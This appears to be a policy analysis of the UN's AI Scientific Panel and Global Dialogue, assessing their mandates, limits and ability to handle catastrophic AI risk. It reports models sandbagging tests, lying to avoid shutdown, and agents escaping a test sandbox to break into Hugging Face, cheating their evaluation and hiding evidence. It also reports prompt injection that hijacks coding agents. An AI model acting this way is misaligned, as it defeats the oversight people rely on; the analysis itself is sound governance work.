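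The Panel's mandate was narrowed during drafting to exclude military AI. The second revision only described the Global Digital Compact, in passing, as an agreement about non-military matters. In June the drafters added that the resolution did not cover military uses of AI, and the July draft before the UN General Assembly extended this exclusion to all of the Panel's work. The Panel's members have since concluded that chemical and biological misuse is outside their mandate where it concerns the military.

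The phrase "timely and responsive outputs" had also disappeared by the second revision. The full draft of March 2025 had called for such outputs, including the annual report. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) based a schedule on that phrase, in which each working group would publish a report every half-year, an update six months later and special reports on urgent topics. The second revision instead required one annual report and let members add briefs if they wished. Members can still respond quickly, as they did in September 2026, but they are not required to.

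In every version from the second revision onwards, the Panel was to synthesize existing research without prescribing policy, and the UN was to support it from existing resources. None of these versions gave the Panel a right to inspect anything or to obtain information from anyone.

### What the Panel may not do

The Panel has no right to test a model, demand data from a company, enter a laboratory or issue a binding warning. A member who works at a university can test a model there and publish results that the Panel can then cite, but needs the same permission from the developer as any other researcher.

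This matters most for models that companies have not released. The Panel described one promising safety method, training a program to detect from a model's internal signals whether the model is being honest. For a closed model, outsiders can check such a detector only if the developer gives them deeper access than the public has. The Panel cannot find out whether the method works on a particular company's newest system. Governments have some legal rights to information, but the Panel found that even their experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. The Panel itself may "consult informally" with outsiders. Guterres could not require experts from frontier laboratories and safety institutes to engage with the Panel, but he encouraged them to after the brief on Hugging Face, as dpa-AFX reported.

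Governments had reasons for these limits. Oweke recalls that almost everyone wanted the Panel to be independent of large technology companies, but that its independence from governments was contentious. Developing countries asked for a modest channel through which states could guide the Panel's administration, and for a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The rule against recommending policy made such a channel less necessary, since governments have less reason to control a text that makes no policy recommendations. In the IPCC, by contrast, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. An assessment cycle takes six to seven years, and approval has become harder as climate policy has become more divisive. If the AI Panel had been free to tell states what to do, they would probably have insisted on similar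 control over its reports.

The limits also made it easier for states to agree. The United States called even this Panel an "overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", and a panel with inspectors would have met more resistance, especially from the countries where frontier developers are based. Companies would also have objected, because few would willingly show an unreleased model to a body that includes a competitor's executive.

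Independence is a good reason to keep policy recommendations out of a scientific report, because governments would fight over the recommendations and might discredit the science along with them. It does not justify denying scientists access to data. An auditor is independent of the company she audits and still has a right to see its books. She would be less independent if she had to rely on what the managers published.

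Tucker and colleagues pointed out that the Panel criticises developers for assessing the safety of their own products, yet draws much of its own evidence on AI's capabilities from developers and people close to them. They rightly think the Panel should explain how it corrects for this. But part of the problem comes from its terms of reference, which only let members synthesize existing research, so they depend on whoever produces it. If a company discovers a dangerous ability in a model and doesn't publish the finding, the Panel can't take it into account. The members warned of an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers must act before the evidence is complete or wait until it may be too late. Because the Panel has to wait for others to publish, its assessments will often come late.

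The rule against prescribing policy does less harm. The Panel could report how often a system evades a particular safeguard in tests and leave the response to governments. That figure would help a regulator more than general advice to be careful. But the Panel has no reliable way to obtain it when the developer prefers to keep it private.

### The Panel against the five conditions

The Panel meets none of the five conditions of ownership in full. Its mandate allows it to assess catastrophic AI risk outside the military domain, but not to manage it. The assessment is largely optional, because the annual report need not deal with that risk and the members decide whether to write a brief. Unlike the weather service under the new flood law, the Panel has no fixed threshold at which it must warn a particular recipient. Its members could notice a grave danger in October and wait until the May report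 to disclose it without breaking any rule.

The mandate could grow, and the members have written that they are ready to take on new tasks that governments set. Waiting to be asked does not meet van de Poel and Sand's standard for taking on a responsibility early. But a panel that may not prescribe policy is in a poor position to campaign for more powers.

The Panel has the expertise to judge published evidence as well as anyone. Its members include some of the world's most accomplished AI researchers and, according to the UN's *Panel Members*, people with backgrounds in government, companies and civil society. But the Panel cannot obtain information that developers keep to themselves, and the first signs of a catastrophe might well be in that information.

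The Panel's members choose what to write about between annual reports, and no government or UN official can change the text. This protects the quality of their warnings, but the Panel has no authority over developers or governments, so its members have no way to make a dangerous system safer or delay its release.

The Panel had enough resources to produce a preliminary report and one brief within seven months of its first meeting. It relies on unpaid work and on donors who can stop giving. None of its money or staff is for reducing risks, so it could not act on its findings even if the General Assembly allowed it to.

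The Panel is only weakly answerable, and for its work, not for the risk. UN regulations govern the members' conduct, member states can question the Co-Chairs, and the Assembly can decide in the 2027 review not to continue the Panel. These are reasonable ways to hold an adviser to account, and governments could use them to punish careless or biased science. But the resolution includes no standard for judging whether a warning came too late and no procedure for finding out why the members missed a danger.

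## What the Panel has said about catastrophic risk

Only a small part of the 58-page preliminary report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concerns catastrophe. The Panel used the word "catastrophic" in the executive summary and again in a passage on AI agents, where it urged society not to build or deploy systems "with a potential for catastrophic harm". It did not define the term or estimate how likely such harm is or when it might occur.

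The summary describes both misuse and loss of control. AI might let individuals with little skill do damage in areas such as fraud, disinformation, cyberattacks and biotechnology. Nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems, or a scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. Groups of agents may also create new risks when they interact. The list of misuses mixes ordinary crime with possible disasters, and the members did not explain which could become catastrophic, or how, so a minister who read only the summary would not know what to prepare for.

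### Testing, control and security

Much of the Panel's concern comes from the weakness of safety tests. A model may have seen the answers to a public test during training, in which case a high score shows memory rather than ability. Many tests have also become too easy to distinguish between very capable models. More worryingly, a model that can both mislead people and recognise when they are testing it could deliberately score badly on a test for dangerous abilities, whether or not anyone told it to. Its developer might then release it, believing it was harmless.

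The members called these difficulties "serious but not insurmountable" and listed some responses. Testers can make a model carry out a task in a working computer environment. These tests are harder to memorise than a quiz but more expensive to build. Testers can also read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, although this helps only if the reasoning reflects what the model is doing. Developers can monitor a model's behaviour after release, but not when people download it and run it on their own machines.

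The Panel wrote that the risk of losing control of AI "grows significantly" as people give AI systems more freedom to act. Existing oversight cannot deal with a model that hides its abilities or intentions. AI's growing role in AI research adds to the risk. On RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, AI agents outperformed human researchers on tasks of up to two hours but succeeded less often on eight-hour tasks. Developers reportedly use AI to write 75 per cent of their new code. Some forecasters expect each generation of AI to speed up work on the next, which would make it harder for people to control systems that could eventually outsmart them.

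The members noted that adding a human reviewer at the end of a process, or even at every step, does not automatically improve the result. They would assign people to decisions that involve great uncertainty or ethical judgement, or that no program can check. So far nobody has turned "human oversight" into a requirement that an inspector could measure.

The references behind these claims vary in strength. The Panel cited research from 2025 for the claim that models can recognise tests and underperform on them, a survey from 2024 for the claim that models have lied and cheated to avoid a shutdown, and a paper from 2015 for the claim that reliable methods of control are lacking. It gave no references in the paragraph where it said that the risk of losing control is growing. That claim may well be right, but a sceptical government would want more evidence before it restricted a profitable industry.

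The evidence on software security is better. Besides the flaws in OpenBSD and Linux, the Panel described one in FFmpeg, a video-processing program used worldwide. The flaw had remained for 16 years in code that automated testing tools had run five million times. In CyberGym, a test in which an agent must reproduce known flaws in real software, the best success rate rose from 22.6 to 83.1 per cent in a year. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. These figures come from Mozilla itself, so they do not depend on an AI developer's account of its own product.

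These numbers measure how well AI finds flaws, not how much damage anyone has done by exploiting them, and defenders can use the same skill. AI agents are also easy to attack. Attackers hid instructions in documents that widely used coding agents read, and tricked the agents into running malicious commands in up to 84 per cent of attempts. Someone who hijacked an agent this way would only need to find one that a company had connected to something important, and would not need a powerful model of their own.

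The Panel was much less sure about biology. It said it could not yet draw confident conclusions about the malicious use of chemical and biological technology by private groups. Studies suggest that AI is lowering the expertise a person needs to develop and use a biological agent, but the extent of this effect and the conditions under which it could lead to a deliberate pandemic "remain poorly understood".

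### Three months' work

The members finished the report within about three months of their first meeting. They worked only from existing research, listing 386 references, and left wider consultation with outside experts until afterwards. Ressa told journalists at the launch on 1 July that the writing took about a month and a half and that the figures ran only through May, according to the United Nations' transcript.

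According to the report's disclaimer, there was "broad consensus", but members are not expected to agree with every point. Ressa made a stronger claim at the launch, calling the report the minimum that all 40 agreed on and "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She said that a group of scientists who have to agree will move towards the centre, and that the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation.

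If she is right, the report is more likely to understate catastrophic risk than to exaggerate it, because experts find it especially hard to agree about a disaster that has never happened. A danger is not necessarily small because the members left it out. But outsiders cannot check how the negotiation went, since the report doesn't describe the claims that members disputed or dropped. The Panel is supposed to document scientific disagreements as well as agreement. The report does this for the economy, giving forecasts that differ by a factor of ten, but not for loss of control.

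Bengio described that disagreement to journalists in more detail than the report did. He said some researchers think AI has reached a plateau. He saw no evidence of one, but said companies might "hit a wall" the next month. Others expect rapid progress to continue. He then described recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system as good as the best human researchers designs a better system, which designs a better one still. Because a company could run millions of copies at once, each step might be faster than the last. Some people in the industry thought this might be only 18 months or two years away. Bengio said he did not know, but that it was plausible and "we're not ready".

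Ressa also went beyond the report, which contains no finding about human extinction. In the press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), she called the risks "to societies, to security, and to our species" too high. By September she was criticising a debate in which the risk is "either existential" or unimportant, as The Straits Times reported. At the same event, Panel member Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind said that "investing in fear is not that helpful", and Bengio asked people to separate what scientists know from what they can only "plausibly" extrapolate. That distinction is also useful for reading the Co-Chairs' personal warnings, which reflect the judgement of two well-informed people but which the other 38 members did not sign.

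Both Co-Chairs refused to recommend anything on the Panel's behalf. An Al Jazeera reporter asked why the Panel had not proposed an international body to examine new models before release. Bengio answered that recommendations would make the Panel's work political and "pollute" its ability to provide evidence. He also said that he and Ressa take part in policy debates outside the Panel, as many scientists do.

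### The other report that Bengio chairs

The International AI Safety Report 2026 covers catastrophic AI risk in more detail than the Panel's report. Bengio and colleagues published it on 3 February, five months before the Panel's report. It has 220 pages and 1,451 references, and it covers only general-purpose AI and its risks. The Panel's report is about a quarter as long and also covers crop forecasts, school lessons and the fate of small languages.

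Unlike the Panel, the Safety Report has no UN mandate, though its advisory panel includes nominees from more than 30 countries, the European Union and the OECD. Neither tells governments what to do. The Australian government, which had a representative on the advisory panel, notes that the Safety Report makes no specific policy recommendations.

The two reports overlap too much to count as independent confirmations of the same danger. The Panel cited the Safety Report for the evidence dilemma, for its statement that safety depends largely on developers' goodwill, and for its account of how AI behaviour can diverge from human goals. The Panel added agreement among people from 37 countries, including China, Russia and the United States. Ressa said at the launch that differences between nations had not been the hardest part. This agreement makes the existing evidence harder for a government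 to dismiss as the view of a few rich countries, though it contributes little new evidence about AI.

### A real case of agents out of control

In September the Panel published stronger evidence on loss of control in its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, which covers the agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* reports that OpenAI had been testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. The agents got out of their restricted test environment, reached the internet and used stolen or compromised credentials to enter Hugging Face. dpa-AFX reported that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an internal software tool not designed for communication between agents.

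The members distinguished this from an ordinary malfunction, in a passage quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. A system that gives a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge will usually improve as it becomes more competent, but one that pursues a goal its users did not intend, a problem researchers call misalignment, may become more dangerous because it gets better at reaching that goal. The Panel classed the Hugging Face case as misalignment because the agents had worked together to cheat on their evaluation and hide the evidence, which no developer had asked them to do.

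The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI drew two lessons that call for different remedies. The first is that OpenAI overlooked basic security. Its network isolation, handling of passwords and other credentials, monitoring and response all failed at once, and a more careful company could do better. The second is that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety rules and conceal what they did. If so, better security may contain today's agents but fail against later ones that can understand the safeguards and plan around them.

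The brief gives the July warning a firmer basis because the agents broke into another company's working systems rather than a laboratory copy. But the agents were taking part in a test, and Hindustan Times noted that any lack of guardrails was by design, so the case does not establish how often a commercial product would behave this way. People also stopped the agents, so the incident falls well short of what Stix and colleagues class as strict loss of control. The Panel's members did not predict a severe loss of control, but they refused to treat their own uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable.

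They also suggested that companies' own governance may no longer be enough, and that AI safety may now partly concern "collective security" because a failure in one company can spread across borders. Collective security is normally the job of states acting together. The suggestion therefore moves part of the responsibility for loss of control away from the developer, but it doesn't settle which states or institutions should take it.

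### How much can change between reports

The evidence dilemma is about when to act. A government that acts early may choose the wrong rule and will have little proof to offer those who object. If it waits, it will know more, but the harm may already have happened, and some of it may be irreversible. Ressa said at the launch that policy fails both when it waits for evidence and when it acts without it. Bengio advised looking for decisions that would make sense under any plausible course of AI progress.

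The Panel cited a study that measures the length of software tasks AI agents can complete, where length means the time a human expert would need. This length has doubled every four to seven months. The Panel says its next annual report is due in May 2027, ten months after its first. If the trend continues, task length would grow between the two reports by a factor of about 2.7 at the slow rate (2^(10/7)) or 5.7 at the fast rate (2^(10/4)).

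| Period | Growth if length doubles every 7 months | Growth if length doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months, if the Panel updated its findings quarterly | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 10 months, from July 2026 to May 2027 | 2.7 times | 5.7 times |
| 12 months, from the latest figures in the first report to May 2027 | 3.3 times | 8 times |

Suppose an attack on a power grid would take a skilled person ten working days, and the best agents in July 2026 could complete tasks that take such a person two days. By May 2027, they could complete tasks of about five days at the slow rate and eleven days at the fast rate. At the fast rate, the agents would have become able to carry out the attack between one annual report and the next.

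All of this assumes that the trend holds, but progress might stall, or it might speed up if AI takes over more AI research. A chart in the Panel's report shows the doubling time falling to 4.6 months after October 2024, which would mean that the time agents can work grows about 4.5 times in ten months. The trend also covers only certain software tasks. Danger does not rise in proportion to how long an agent can work, and that length does not show whether the agent will obey instructions.

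More frequent reports would solve only part of the problem, because the underlying research is slow too. Bengio pointed out that studies of AI's effect on jobs take one or two years, and the technology advances in the meantime. The Hugging Face brief took much less time, but it covered a past event that OpenAI had disclosed.

### What the members left out

The largest omission is military AI, which the General Assembly excluded from the Panel's work. This boundary is awkward for a report on catastrophic risk because the same model can find software flaws for a criminal or an army. The members can study how AI might help a private group make a biological weapon, but not how it might help an army make one. They also may not study whether armed forces could lose control of their own AI agents. A government that relied only on the Panel would therefore have an incomplete picture of the danger,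 even if the Panel's civilian work was good.

The Panel did not include loss of control in its July list of subjects for briefs, although the subject appears in its findings. It also did not include loss of control among its examples of subjects where the evidence is too weak for firm conclusions, although it described the problem of keeping agents controllable as unsolved. The members had left room for urgent subjects, and they used it well in September. But the Panel still has not published a schedule for returning to loss of control, so the next assessment may have to wait for the annual report or another accident.

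These gaps are hard to reconcile with the members' view of the UN. When explaining what makes their work distinctive, they assumed that the UN is "the foremost global forum" for cross-border dangers of this size. They attributed this view to the advisory body's 2024 report and the Global Digital Compact. The passage they quoted from the Compact commits states to identify and reduce risks and to ensure human oversight of technology, but it does not rank the UN above other forums. Elsewhere in their report, they were more modest, describing a UN platform for talks with developers as complementary to existing meetings.

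The premise would be more convincing if UN members took up the scientists' offer of further work and asked, for example, for a regular assessment of loss of control or a list of the evidence that would justify stopping a release. The assessment would fit within the Panel's existing mandate, but the list would come close to a policy recommendation. Ressa told reporters at the launch that deciding what to do was not the scientists' job and that "the prescribing happens next week in Geneva", where the states would meet.

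## What the Global Dialogue can decide

The governments that met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 prescribed nothing, although Ressa had told reporters that the prescribing would happen there. They had no procedure for it. The General Assembly set up the Dialogue to discuss cooperation and exchange experience, and the only text it requested from each meeting is a summary by the two Co-Chairs. Bengio nonetheless told delegates at the opening that policy recommendations were their role, according to the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, an automatic transcript of the session.

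The Dialogue can bring parties together and set their agenda, but it cannot bind them. Its meetings can still change what governments do. If the Co-Chairs of the next Dialogue schedule a session on AI agents that people cannot stop, every delegation that wants to speak will need a position, and in some capitals an official will have to think about the subject for the first time.

Speaking in public also makes it harder for a government to change its mind quietly. At the Geneva session on safety, France's representative said that states must jointly address the independent evaluation of AI models before release, according to the United Nations transcript *Thematic discussion 3*. If France later opposed a rule requiring such evaluation, other governments and French campaigners could quote that statement.

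Nonbinding agreements can also become the basis of binding rules. The OECD's AI principles are voluntary, but a Japanese government adviser told the same session that Japan had based its AI guidelines and AI law on them. The G7 countries also drew on the principles for the Hiroshima Process, which includes a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers.

This kind of influence depends on what other people decide later, so it suits problems that leave countries time to change their laws. It is much weaker against a dangerous model that a company intends to release next month.

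### Two days a year

The Dialogue lasts at most two days and takes place alongside another UN conference, alternating between Geneva and New York. It must include a segment for senior government representatives, the Panel's presentation of its report, and thematic discussions. The President of the General Assembly appoints two Co-Chairs for each Dialogue, one from a developed and one from a developing country, who choose the main topics and write the summary. Because governments do not negotiate the summary, the Co-Chairs can record a view that some governments dislike, but no government is committed to anything in it.

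The UN General Assembly said the discussions should help AI contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets on matters such as poverty, health and education, and should help close digital divides between and within countries. Preventing a catastrophe is not part of that purpose. The Assembly listed seven themes under the purpose, and the United Nations grouped them into four sessions for the Geneva meeting.

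| Session in Geneva | Themes from the resolution | Connection to catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunities and implications | Social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications | Mostly indirect |
| Bridging AI divides | Gaps in capacity; open-source software, open data and open models | Trained staff can act on warnings, but nobody can recall an open model |
| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Safe, secure and trustworthy systems; compatibility between countries' approaches | The closest |
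| Human rights | Human rights; transparency, accountability and human oversight | Close, if oversight includes the ability to stop a system |

Even the two themes closest to catastrophic risk, safe systems and human oversight, need not involve it. Oversight can mean that a person checks a program's decision about a loan, or that people can shut down an agent that acts against their wishes. Speakers in Geneva tended to give examples of the first kind. Guterres insisted that humans must make and answer for decisions in justice, healthcare and policing, and Brazil's representative mentioned jobs, credit and public services. A government could ensure human oversight in all of these areas and still have no way to stop an agent that escaped human control.

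### The first meeting

EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports that more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states took part. The Co-Chairs' figures are lower, possibly because some people registered but did not come. With so many delegations, speaking time was short. Panellists in the safety session had three minutes each for their main remarks, and the moderator cut several of them off. If each of the 163 delegations that the Co-Chairs counted spoke for three minutes, the statements would take more than eight hours.

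The organisers had also held six months of consultations, which produced over 1,500 written submissions. Only governments gave first place to capacity-building, which means helping countries acquire the skills, equipment and institutions to use and govern AI. Most other groups put safety first, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a copy of the UN's press release.

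The governments' choice of capacity-building is easy to defend. A ministry with no AI specialists can do little with a warning about loss of control, and some of the skills that help a country use AI also help it test AI. But capacity-building money can equally fund chatbots for farmers, and the submissions don't specify how much would go to safety.

Guterres put safety at the top of his list in Geneva. He called for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify their risks. His most specific safety proposal, however, was a pledge on children, with three rules for companies: test any system a child can reach, prevent it from producing sexual images of children, and connect a child in distress to a person. He proposed no equally specific rules for frontier systems.

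Speakers in the safety session spent much of their time on interoperability, or making different countries' rules work together. An adviser from the United Arab Emirates said that no two regulators mean the same thing by "high-risk" AI. There is also no shared system for reporting incidents, so a failure in one country can recur in another before regulators there have heard of it. The session's co-chair from Costa Rica proposed that countries agree on shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports before the 2027 Dialogue. She also wanted a way to trace who had delegated a task to an AI agent and an effective way to revoke the agent's permissions. This came close to addressing the problem of control, but revoking permissions works only if the agent cannot get around the restriction.

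France's representative said that some models were already being withdrawn from the market as too dangerous to put in anyone's hands. Latvia asked for shared tests and incident reports, Brazil defended each state's right to its own rules, and South Africa wanted better coordination. In that session, none of these four governments proposed an emergency plan or a level of capability at which a developer should stop.

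A representative of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail, repeated the Panel's warning that AI agents may not follow instructions. He or she argued that postal services should build in oversight from the start rather than reconstruct it after a failure. The head of WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works on video evidence, said that people discussing AI safety instinctively turn to catastrophic risk, while the most widespread harm, the loss of a shared sense of what is real, is already happening.

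The Co-Chairs found four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

- AI holds promise for development but has wide social, economic and ethical implications.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills determine which countries can benefit.
- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter throughout the life of an AI system.
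- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a distinctive place to meet.

None of the four items on the list mentions loss of control, a capability threshold or an emergency. People may still have raised these subjects, because the list covers only matters on which the Co-Chairs saw views converging. But the Co-Chairs evidently did not see enough agreement on catastrophic risk to list it separately.

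In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five civil society coalitions urged the Co-Chairs to make a precautionary approach the baseline for developing and deploying AI. They also wanted the summary to call for bans or moratoria on certain uses, including systems that meaningfully enhance chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. Neither request appears among the four areas.

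### Where commitments are most likely

In an October 2026 article for EJIL: Talk!, Yohannes Eneyew Ayalew, José-Miguel Bello y Villarino and Fleur Johns looked for common ground in delegations' written statements and found little on human rights. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay referred to human rights explicitly, while Japan, Türkiye and the main bloc of developing countries, which spoke together with China, did not mention them. Many participants wanted some coordination of rules, but they wrote very little about where states could ensure that AI does not endanger peace or security.

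They think universal access to AI, together with the ability to set conditions on that access, is the theme that could deliver commitments. This forecast is plausible because the theme fits the purpose that the Assembly gave the Dialogue, matches what governments ranked first, and is something most governments already want.

A deal on access could lower or raise catastrophic risk. Wider access would let more countries examine the systems they depend on, but it could also make powerful models available to more people who want to misuse them. Much would depend on the conditions of the deal. Governments could, for example, offer subsidised computing power to countries that agree to report serious incidents. If the conditions didn't cover safety, the Dialogue could meet its own goals without making a catastrophe less likely.

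### Common understandings

The Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue must hold consultations on "common understandings", the only planned step towards agreement among governments. On 16 October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of the Republic of Korea, both ambassadors to the UN, as Co-Chairs. The second Dialogue will take place on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, so they have less than seven months to prepare. The agreed text will then feed into the 2027 review and further discussions.

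The Assembly limited the subject to "priority areas" for international AI governance. A list of priorities alone would commit governments to little more than discussing them. In June 2025, negotiators still planned a full resolution on AI governance, with facilitators to lead the talks, according to CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*.

Companies, researchers and civil society groups may contribute to the common understandings, but the consultations are between governments. Governments, the only group that ranked capacity-building first, will therefore negotiate the text, while most of the groups that ranked safety first can only send in their views. The Assembly also told the Co-Chairs, Williams and Cha, to take into account earlier summaries and contributions from stakeholders, but it did not mention the Panel's reports. The Co-Chairs are free to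 use those reports, but governments could still agree on a text that omits loss of control, even if the Panel devotes half of its next report to it.

A good text could still be useful. In it, governments could name loss of control as a priority, define a serious incident involving an AI agent, and each promise to designate an office to receive warnings about such incidents. National legislators could copy the definition, and a company could report the same incident to several regulators on one form. An official who learned of a dangerous agent would know which office to contact in each of the other countries.

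The definitions would matter as much as the priorities. A representative of the technology company Infosys told the safety session that his firm had tried to match different sets of AI rules automatically. He said "transparency" appeared in both the EU's AI Act and an international standard, but the standard required a model to be explainable, while the EU law required a company to keep logs and other evidence. Governments could likewise all endorse "human oversight" but understand it in incompatible ways.

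Common understandings, however well drafted, would not give anyone the right to test a model or halt its release. A government that promised to designate an office and did not would face embarrassment at most. Governments also could not use them to address military AI.

Getting even this far will be difficult. Annalena Baerbock, then President of the General Assembly, said at a UN technology summit that week that agreement among 193 member states is "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). A senior official of the UN's telecommunications agency thought binding global frameworks were essentially out of reach in the current political climate, and expected national rules and company policies to spread across borders instead. Others at the summit put more hope in technical standards. The agency has already adopted a standard for benchmarking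 the large models that many AI products are built on, and engineers can revise a benchmark without a treaty.

The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes a roadmap to keep the process moving by turning the Dialogue's priorities into a sequence of practical steps. This would make it easier to notice when governments had stalled, but they would still have to choose to take each step.

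### A voice for exposed countries

There is a good case for the Dialogue even if it never produces a rule. At present, a few companies and governments decide for everyone how much danger from AI is acceptable. Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, who co-chaired the safety session, said that a safety standard set by a few "is not accountable, and it is not safe." People in Togo or Paraguay would also suffer from a global catastrophe, but their governments have no say in developers' decisions and no seat at the G7. The Dialogue lets those governments object in public, in front of the countries where the developers are based.

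Smaller countries also bring information that larger ones may lack. Latvia's representative said that people gathering text to train a multilingual model had to remove millions of articles planted by a disinformation network. They had no channel for warning others who might be training on the same material. A country that discovered a more dangerous form of tampering would have the same difficulty.

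The Dialogue also brings rivals together. Brookings reported that the United States sent an official from the White House science office. China has said it wants the Dialogue and its own planned AI organisation to reinforce each other. At a private discussion Brookings held later in July, more than one participant saw the Geneva meeting as the first real opportunity for developing countries to shape global AI governance.

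Others at that discussion found the Geneva debates abstract, and taking part is worth less if nobody has to respond. The civil society coalitions complained that they had few opportunities to engage directly with governments. Some people could not attend at all. A speaker from an Indian research centre told the safety session that he was standing in for a colleague who had failed to get a visa at short notice. These faults can be fixed, and none of them means that a smaller club would serve exposed countries better. But speaking at the Dialogue gives those countries influence over the risk only if those who control the technology take some account of what they say.

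### The Dialogue against the five conditions

The Dialogue's mandate is wider than the Panel's in one respect, because its participants may discuss and even recommend what governments should do. They may also discuss catastrophic risk from civilian AI under the heading of safety. But the Assembly did not ask them to manage that risk, and the Co-Chairs can leave it off the agenda. The mandate to meet may also be short, because the Assembly called for a Dialogue every year but arranged only the first two. Participants in the Brookings discussion understood that the Assembly had authorised only one more.

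Participants rely on the Panel's report, written submissions and whatever governments and companies choose to tell them, and have no right to further information. The advisory body that proposed the Dialogue had wanted states to use it to report AI incidents voluntarily, but the Assembly provided only for sharing "best practices and lessons learned". The Dialogue will next meet more than seven months after the Panel's September brief on the Hugging Face attack, and the Assembly made no provision for an emergency session.

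The ministers who attend the Dialogue can propose laws at home, and some supervise regulators that could fine a developer or block a product. The Dialogue adds nothing to these powers. One speaker at the Brookings discussion thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions, as a conductor leads an orchestra, but governments have not agreed to follow the Dialogue's lead.

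Like the Panel, the Dialogue relies on existing UN resources and donations, which can pay for delegates from developing countries to travel. The UN's telecommunications agency and UNESCO, its agency for education, science and culture, coordinated the work for the Geneva meeting. Amandeep Singh Gill's office, which also coordinates the Panel's secretariat, is taking over for New York. These arrangements are enough to run a conference, but they don't pay for anyone to watch for dangerous systems or respond to an accident.

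The Dialogue is weakest on answerability because it is an event, not an organisation. Governments can question the Panel's Co-Chairs about a warning they missed. The Dialogue's Co-Chairs change every year, and their duties are to choose topics, write a summary and, in 2027, hold consultations. If a catastrophe happened in the months after a meeting, they could truthfully say they had done their duties. Each government would still answer to its citizens for what it did at home, but no one would have to explain why the Dialogue had failed to prevent the disaster.

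## Legal authority and the states that hold power over frontier AI

The Panel and the Dialogue have no authority over AI developers, and the General Assembly could not have given them any, because it has none itself. Article 10 of the UN Charter allows the Assembly to discuss any matter within the Charter's scope and make recommendations about it. Articles 11 to 14 apply this power to particular subjects, including disarmament, economic and social cooperation, and situations that could harm relations between countries. They also bar the Assembly from making recommendations on a dispute while the Security Council is dealing with it, unless the Council asks. Article 22 allows the Assembly to create subsidiary organs, but the Assembly cannot give them power over states that it does not have.

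If 192 countries voted for a resolution telling a company to stop training a dangerous model, and only the company's home country voted against it, the home country would have no legal duty to stop the company. The other 192 would have no such duty either if the company moved its computers to one of them.

The Assembly has binding powers over the UN's own affairs, including setting the budget and each member's share of it. Under Article 19, a country loses its vote if its arrears reach two full years' contributions, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* explains. The Assembly could therefore give a body a clear mandate to manage catastrophic AI risk, fund it from compulsory contributions and hold it accountable for its failures, which are three of the five conditions of ownership. It could not give that body the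 right to see a company's test results or to halt a release.

The Security Council can bind states, because all UN members agree under Article 25 of the UN Charter to carry out its decisions. To use its strongest powers, the Council must first find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression under Article 39. It can then call for temporary measures under Article 40, impose sanctions such as a trade embargo under Article 41 and, if sanctions are not enough, turn to military force under Article 42. The Charter dates from 1945 and does not mention AI, but the Council has wide discretion over what counts as a threat, so it could in principle treat a dangerous AI system as one.

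| Route to a rule on AI | Agreement it needs | States it binds |
|---|---|---|
| General Assembly resolution | A majority of those voting, or two thirds on important questions | None |
| Security Council decision | Nine of 15 members, with no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States | All UN members |
| Treaty | Each country's own consent | Those that join |

The United States and China could each veto a Security Council decision on AI or decline to join a treaty. Companies in these two countries build nearly all of the most capable systems.

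### Where the computers and companies are

The United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters and China has 15 per cent, which leaves 10 per cent for everyone else. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported that institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China produced 35, and those in the rest of the world produced 13. The two countries therefore accounted for about 88 per cent of these models. Private firms produced nearly all of that year's notable models.

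These figures leave out secret clusters, and a computer's location does not establish who controls it. They also include many notable models that are too weak to cause a catastrophe. The concentration is probably greater among models that could cause one, because they need the most computing power.

A computing cluster stands on some country's territory, and only that country's police and courts can enter it without the owner's permission. An international rule against training a certain kind of system would therefore work only if the US and Chinese governments enforced it or the companies obeyed it voluntarily. The companies also decide on safeguards, on who gets access and on when a model is too dangerous to release, and they know things about their models that nobody else does. A government can override a company's refusal by passing a law, but it first has to know what to ask for. The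 US government has relied on companies' cooperation. In June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order asking them to voluntarily let federal officials review models before release, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).

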